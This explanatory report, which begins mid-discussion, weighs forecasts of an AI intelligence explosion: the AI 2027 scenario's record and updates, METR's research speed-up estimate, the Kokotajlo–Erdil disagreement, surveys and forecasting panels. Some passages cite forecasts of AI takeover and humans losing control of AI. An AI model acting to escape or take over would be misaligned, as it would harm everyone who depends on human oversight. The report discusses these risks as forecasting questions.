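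The results for individual predictions varied. OpenAI's annual revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the intended pace, or 0.66 times the pace in the mistaken graph. The overall figure depends on how the authors combine results. They preferred to average over categories of prediction, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction was 84%.

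At 65% of the scenario's pace, its takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing and staff to slow, so they adjusted this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In a note added in July, they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%. Without the adjustment for slower growth, that pace would start the takeoff in about August 2027 and end it in late 2028. The August update gave a range of 70% to 90% for the pace.

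These grades are good evidence that the scenario described the period before takeoff fairly well, though it placed events somewhat too early. They are much weaker evidence about the takeoff itself, because revenue and benchmark scores can stay near the predicted path whether or not AI research later accelerates suddenly. The most relevant quantity, AI's effect on the speed of software research, was behind schedule in February, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how large that effect was in early 2025.

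### The November 2026 update

In November, the speed-up due to AI appeared to be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Lifland and colleagues calculated a 1.7-fold speed-up by combining METR's figure of a doubling at Anthropic with AI's 80% share of the credit (2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.7). Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given a chance of under 4% that the speed-up would be that large by November.

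In August, Kokotajlo had given a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. He and the other authors now think one will probably arrive in 2027, and their 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 is a separate forecast. They used several methods to date the SAR:

| Method | Date for a SAR | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Leaves out further acceleration |
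| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 | Staff may overestimate the benefit |
| Extend the levels of automation that Anthropic reports | Late 2027 | Leaves out further acceleration |
| Extend the growth in AI's contribution per point on the capabilities index (ECI) | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much AI already helped a year earlier |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 | Assumes that software progress can run away without more chips |
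| Keep only AI Futures Model simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | Relies on simulations that the August forecast considered unlikely |

Most of these dates fall within about a year of each other, but several of the methods rely on information from Anthropic, and some on METR's estimate in particular. If that estimate is too high, several of the dates are too early. At 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold, which is the figure the authors use for May 2026. If AI deserves 44% of the credit, as Tadepalli estimates, its contribution would be about 1.4-fold.

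The group got the February date by discarding those of its existing simulations in which AI's contribution in November 2026 does not match METR's estimate. This is a reasonable way to learn from new evidence if the model's structure is right, but the remaining simulations may match for the wrong reasons. In the median remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding the same autumn that models' designs for new AI tests were of no use to its staff. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the filtered model gave a later date.

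Filtering may also make the takeoff that follows look faster. The authors had built the December model so that rapid progress in coding tended to go with rapid progress in research taste, so simulations with early dates tended to have fast takeoffs too. Kokotajlo had doubts about this link because he thought a late takeoff might be extremely fast, since companies would have accumulated so many chips by then.

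Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings are not evidence about the step from SAR to TED-AI, because an AI could become excellent at AI research and still lack the data it needs for other kinds of work. This is a strong objection to the TED-AI forecast, since the model converts research ability into general ability only roughly, but it does not affect the SAR forecast. A SAR might also find ways to collect the missing data, which would weaken the objection.

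Tadepalli also doubts the high speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report. By his calculation, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of about 1.3. That figure understates the full benefit of AI, because GPT-5.2 was already useful. Still, asking people what they would give up seems to produce much lower estimates than asking how many times faster they work.

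### Responding to evidence or fitting the model to it

Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, and the AI Futures Project has done so in both directions. Its revisions in April and November followed publicly reported measurements. Kokotajlo's August range for the AC already included all of 2027, so his new forecast was well within his published uncertainty. Mowshowitz thinks many people responded too slowly, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster internal progress for months.

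The whole history is harder to explain this way. The longest delay came from rebuilding the model while AI was improving quickly. The choice between two plausible curves changed the forecast by five years. Lifland's change in November was also much larger than Kokotajlo's. In August he had given the AC, an earlier milestone, only a 10% chance of arriving before June 2027 and a 50% chance before January 2030. The model allows such different dates under settings its own creators consider reasonable that it does not narrow the date very much.

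However, the model cannot fit every result. In August it implied a probability of at least 96% that AI's contribution in November would be below 1.7-fold. If METR's estimate is right, that prediction failed. The authors considered possible causes, including wrong settings and missing parts of the model, but reached no firm conclusion. Until they find the cause, the update is better evidence that their earlier dates were too late than that any of the new dates is right.

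The filtered model can be tested soon. Its median date for a SAR is February 2027, so in about half of the remaining simulations, AI goes from assisting Anthropic's researchers to replacing them within three or four months of the forecast. If another measurement in early 2027 found that the pace of research had barely risen since November, it could count against many of those simulations before their dates had passed.

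## How far individual and group forecasts diverge

In late November 2026, about three weeks after METR released its findings on Anthropic, well-informed forecasters still disagreed widely. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while Ege Erdil put it at around 20%. AI researchers have given much later dates in surveys, but the main surveys are years old, and AI has since done things the researchers expected to take decades.

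### Forecasts from late 2026

Several of the clearest forecasts come from Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. On 16 November, Patel interviewed Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Eleven days later, Patel brought together Kokotajlo and Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher who now works at Google DeepMind (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI.

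| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI fully automates AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 | Companies already seem close |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | An explosion produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Progress will probably accelerate a lot after automation |
| Ege Erdil | The same explosion | About 20% before 2029 | Too little evidence that better software alone can keep the loop going |
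| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Doubts about the same loop |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows development | Automation is adding more and better research labour |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | AI research is easy to check |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Companies' own accounts of faster progress |
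| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 | AI is speeding up research |
| Arvind Narayanan | AI transforms the economy | Over decades | Organisations adopt new technology slowly |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. A SAR could arrive in 2028 and superintelligence in 2030, and the economy could still take decades to change. That would fit what Mowshowitz, Patel and Narayanan each expect.

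Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in 2018, but he now puts the risk that AI takes over within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that people urgently need to find out whether AI able to overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away. Christiano doesn't claim to know the date, but he thinks the early dates are likely enough to need attention now.

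Forecasts often become more definite when someone else repeats them. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying he expected people to lose control of AI in that time unless companies slowed down substantially. Patel also wrote in his summary that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. In the conversation, Kokotajlo said only that AI research was slightly more likely than not to be automated that year. His group puts the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

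Many sceptics don't offer a date. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, by the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), describes "responsible" sceptics, including Narayanan, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI policy researcher Séb Krier. They accept that AI is improving rapidly but doubt that it will produce superintelligence as fast as people like Kokotajlo expect. Naam's doubts are more specific, since he calculated how much stronger the feedback loop would have to be.

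### Why Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree

Kokotajlo's date of 2027 and Erdil's of 2040 differ mostly because they refer to different events. Kokotajlo's is for AI taking over AI research, while Erdil's is for full automation, which could come much later. The question about an explosion before 2029 is a better comparison because both men answered it.

Erdil put the chance at "maybe" 10–20% over the next three years, but Patel summarised this as about 20% before 2029, which was only 25 months away. If the chance were spread evenly over time, 20% in three years would mean about 14% before 2029.

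Erdil says the main disagreement is about the "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps accelerating AI research on a fixed stock of chips and produces perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo thinks current weaknesses, such as AI's need for huge amounts of data, will disappear fairly quickly once research speeds up. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to be confident of that.

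Forecasting an explosion requires at least two judgements, one about whether AI will fully automate research in time and another about whether runaway progress will follow. The invented numbers below show how a gap like the one between the two men's forecasts could arise.

| View | Research automated by the end of 2028 | Progress then runs away in time | Chance of an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
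| Confident about both | 75% | 75% | 56% |
| Doubtful only about the second | 75% | 25% | 19% |
| Doubtful about both | 45% | 45% | 20% |

Erdil's explanation suggests that he is closer to the second row than the third. If so, news that AI had automated most of a company's research would not change his forecast much. He would want to see each improvement lead to a larger or quicker one while the company's stock of chips stayed the same.

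Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with James Tillman and Tom Davidson, covers several things that could stop the loop, including the need for large experiments. Davidson doesn't think a data shortage would prevent an explosion. Tillman doubts one estimate of how far an explosion could go. The estimate uses a scaling law for language models to imagine an ideal brain the size of a honeybee's that learns for a million years.

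Kokotajlo and Erdil also give different weight to data from inside AI companies. METR's report was the biggest single influence on the November forecast by Kokotajlo's group. Erdil made his estimate three weeks after the report appeared and still found the evidence insufficient. His position is defensible because METR measured how much AI helps while people still direct the research, whereas he doubts what happens once people no longer direct it. Tillman and Davidson point out that AI companies hold the data that could settle such questions. Erdil works at one of these companies and may know things that outsiders don't, but outsiders can't check whether he does.

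General expectations about the world explain some of the remaining gap. Suppose both men had started with a 1% chance of an explosion in this period. To reach 20%, they would need evidence about 25 times as likely to appear if an explosion were coming as if it were not. To reach 55%, the ratio would have to be about 120. On this assumption, both have moved a long way from an ordinary base rate, and the strength of evidence they would need differs by a factor of about five. Patel writes that neither man considers the difference in their probabilities huge.

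Forecasters therefore probably disagree about an intelligence explosion before 2029 mostly because they expect different bottlenecks. Nobody has direct evidence about those bottlenecks, so forecasts depend on how much weight each forecaster gives to company data and general expectations.

Erdil has also changed his mind, most clearly about an intelligence explosion, to which he now gives a chance of up to one in five. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* describes a 2025 interview in which he and Tamay Besiroglu expected AGI in 2045 or later and found an explosion implausible, although they expected the economy to start doubling every year or two. An earlier median of 2055–2060, in *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, was for US economic growth above 5% a year. The dates 2055, 2045 and 2040 refer to different milestones, so they don't show a steady trend.

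### What AI researchers have told surveys

The largest survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), is a few years old. It repeated most of the questions from surveys in 2016 and 2022. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) analysed the answers of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals.

This survey put the median date for AGI at 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The earlier date comes from asking when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), 1,714 people answered that question, and their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027. The later date comes from 774 responses to a similar question about every occupation, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

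The 69-year gap makes little sense as a prediction about technology, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Perhaps the word "occupation" made people think of particular jobs that seemed hard to automate. A gap this large means that neither date is a precise expert estimate. The date for occupations also moved by 48 years in little more than a year, from 2164 in the 2022 survey.

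The results of such surveys also depend on how researchers analyse them. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that each person gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to fit a complete curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Suppose three people put the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 5%, 10% and 60%. The average is 25% and the median is 10%, and either could appear in a headline.

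AI Impacts also asked each participant one of three questions about an intelligence explosion. One presented the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Participants rated how likely this argument was to be broadly correct. For the other two questions, participants assumed that human-level AI existed. They estimated the chance of much faster technological progress in one, and the chance of AI vastly better than people in the other.

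In each survey since 2016, Grace and colleagues found that a majority of respondents considered the argument at least about as likely as not to be right. This is surprisingly strong support for the general idea of an intelligence explosion. But the question begins with AI already doing nearly all the research, so the answers don't show when respondents expect that to happen. A researcher could, without contradiction, find the argument likely and expect automation in 2116. Someone who agreed could also be imagining a speed-up that took four years to build, which would not count as a sudden takeoff.

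Researchers expected AI to progress in mathematics much more slowly than it has. AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 of them in December 2024. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026, and a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis two months later.

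Newer surveys don't necessarily ask about dates. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of leading models. A researcher could want that because they see a 5% chance of disaster, so the result doesn't imply a timeline.

### Forecasting panels and their record

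The Forecasting Research Institute studies predictions by AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Williams notes that AI reached that standard in July 2025.

Todd joined the institute's current panel, LEAP, in August 2025 and has compared some of its forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

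| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (coding) score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
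| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders predicted would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

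These misses are partly related. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends. Anyone who doubted the faster trend would have guessed too low on most of the capability questions. The results are good evidence that forecasters were slow to accept one change of pace, but weaker evidence that they will always be too slow.

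Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found only one large error among the benchmarks it checked. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had ignored the trend because the test seemed hard. Many also expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that might attract scrutiny.

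Famous predictions have often erred in the other direction, putting AI progress too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled forecasts, and only the one about the Mathematical Olympiad came true. The failures include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate doesn't show how accurate careful forecasters are. It also marks Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 as a failure, although Claude passed that level at Anthropic in 2026.

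Prediction platforms can update every day, but their questions are often about milestones easier than superintelligence. *Futures of Intelligence* reports that in early 2026, about 1,800 forecasters on the platform Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in February 2028. Metaculus defines this by a few specific tests, one of which involves an old Atari game. An AI could pass them all without being able to run a research project, so the date can't be used as a forecast of superintelligence.

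None of these groups has a track record of forecasting intelligence explosions, because there has never been one. Accurate benchmark forecasts are a reason to take a forecaster seriously, but they show skill at extending an existing trend, and the main dispute about an explosion is whether a new trend will begin.

### What a subjective probability can tell people

Patel has described his guests' numbers as subjective betting odds that don't come from any deep model. When Christiano says "maybe a 1/3 chance", he is summarising his impression of many arguments and observations rather than counting past cases, and he probably wouldn't insist that 33% is more accurate than 25%.

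Such a number is still more useful than "possible" or "likely", words that people interpret very differently. It can also guide decisions. If a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a $20 billion loss in an explosion, it is worth buying when the chance of an explosion is above 5%, so Kokotajlo and Erdil should both support it. If it costs $6 billion, the chance has to be above 30%, so only Kokotajlo should support it.

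Their actual views partly follow this pattern. They agree that society needs a serious plan, and that antagonising China is unwise if AI safety may require a treaty. But Erdil thinks it is too early for a pause, which would be a much more expensive precaution. They also differ about how well future AIs would treat people, so the probabilities only partly explain their disagreement.

Forecasters can score a probability once they know the outcome. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In the table, 55% stands for Kokotajlo's "over 50%".

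| Chance given to an explosion before 2029 | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 2% | 0.96 | Less than 0.01 |

Forecasters do best on average by giving the probability they believe, because the penalty grows quickly for confident mistakes. But a single event isn't enough to tell who had the better judgement. An explosion in 2028 would not prove Erdil's 20% estimate unreasonable, though it would count much more heavily against an estimate of 2%.

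Forecasters can build a track record sooner by making smaller predictions. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If he and Kokotajlo each put probabilities on twenty predictions like these, readers could start to assess their judgement from their scores by the end of 2027.

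Some forecasts are harder to score because they are conditional. Christiano's one-in-three chance assumes that nobody slows development. If companies pause for six months and superintelligence doesn't arrive by November 2027, his forecast can't be scored. Real bets have another problem, because money might be worth little to the winner after an AI takeover.

### Incentives and shared opinions

Many of the forecasters have a personal stake in the subject. Christiano is on OpenAI's board, though he gave the interview as a private citizen. Warnings about superintelligence may make OpenAI's products seem more powerful, but they may also encourage governments to restrict those products. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, and now works for a leading AI developer. Kokotajlo's group became famous for the scenario *AI 2027*, so it would gain a great deal of credibility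 if the takeoff happened that year, while commentators known for doubting AI would benefit if it didn't.

These incentives are hard to correct for because most of them could push a forecast either way. For example, Patel disclosed that he had invested in Mechanize, but he expects superintelligence long before Erdil's date for full automation. Readers are better off checking whether an argument depends on private information or on numbers that a company chose to release.

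Forecasters also influence each other. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, one participant says his views depend heavily on whom he has talked with most recently. His median estimate for superintelligence is decades away after he talks with some colleagues, and much closer after he talks with Kokotajlo. Anyone without a firm model is likely to have the same problem.

A shared source has a similar effect. Mowshowitz presents the forecasts by Christiano and by Kokotajlo's group as reactions to METR's report. If METR overestimated the acceleration at Anthropic, both forecasts may be too early for the same reason, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations. Sceptics can share an error too, as the LEAP forecasters did when they put too little weight on the faster trend.

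### What follows from not knowing the date

Uncertainty about when a takeoff will happen spreads the probability over many years, including the next few, so it doesn't rule out a takeoff soon. The table assumes that, from the end of 2026, a takeoff has the same chance of starting each year if it hasn't already started.

| Median date | Chance before 2029 | Chance that it has not started by the end of 2050 |
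|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 29% | 2% |
| 2040 | 9% | 30% |
| 2060 | 4% | 61% |
| 2100 | 2% | 80% |

A forecaster with a median of 2040 would still have to allow about a one-in-eleven chance of a takeoff in the next two years. To put that chance near zero, they would need a specific reason to rule out the early years, such as evidence that the necessary chips could not exist by then, because uncertainty about the timing does not rule those years out.

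The table doesn't support an argument that a takeoff is imminent either. Each row represents almost complete ignorance about the exact year, yet the chance before 2029 ranges from 2% to 29% because it depends on the median, which can't be derived from ignorance. A forecaster can't solve this by dividing the future into "soon" and "not soon" and giving each a 50% chance, because dividing it equally among the 2020s, the 2030s, the 2040s and "later" would give the rest of this decade only 25% on the same evidence.

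Forecasters have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics by decades, which is a good reason to distrust confident late dates for a takeoff. But these errors don't show that a takeoff is imminent. A forecaster who predicted dates that were too late on ten questions may still be right that the eleventh involves a different obstacle, such as a shortage of chips for large experiments.

Williams begins with the general expectation that "crazy things rarely happen". Kokotajlo and others predict the largest and fastest change in human history within a few years, so Williams thinks they need unusually strong evidence. This is a sound starting point, and it guards against treating a few impressive results as conclusive. But it can't settle the question alone, because evidence about AI has to be able to change the initial estimate.

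Williams accepts that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive. He thinks the strongest show at most that the change will be slower, less even and less extreme than the believers expect, not that AI is heading in a different direction. He concludes that sceptics must accept that the believers might be right, and that society should give this possibility heavy weight in its decisions.

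In September 2026, a group of prominent AI researchers and executives made a similar case, warning that a year's worth of advances could come within weeks. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that the group included Hinton, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic. They estimated that once AI could do research at an expert level, a single developer could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers.

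They also said an explosion was far from certain. Limited computing, diminishing returns, slow training runs or difficulties in automating the work could prevent it. They argued for preparing even without a predicted date, because there might be little warning. Once an explosion begins, they wrote, "the window for action may close". They asked governments to require incident reports and independent evaluations, and to create ways to pause some AI work.

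Given the same uncertainty, Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it works only when superintelligence arrives after 2027, or if it depends on everything happening in 2027. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. A government that set up incident reporting in 2027 would benefit whether the takeoff came that year or later, but one that spent its whole AI safety budget that year would have little left for a takeoff in 2035.
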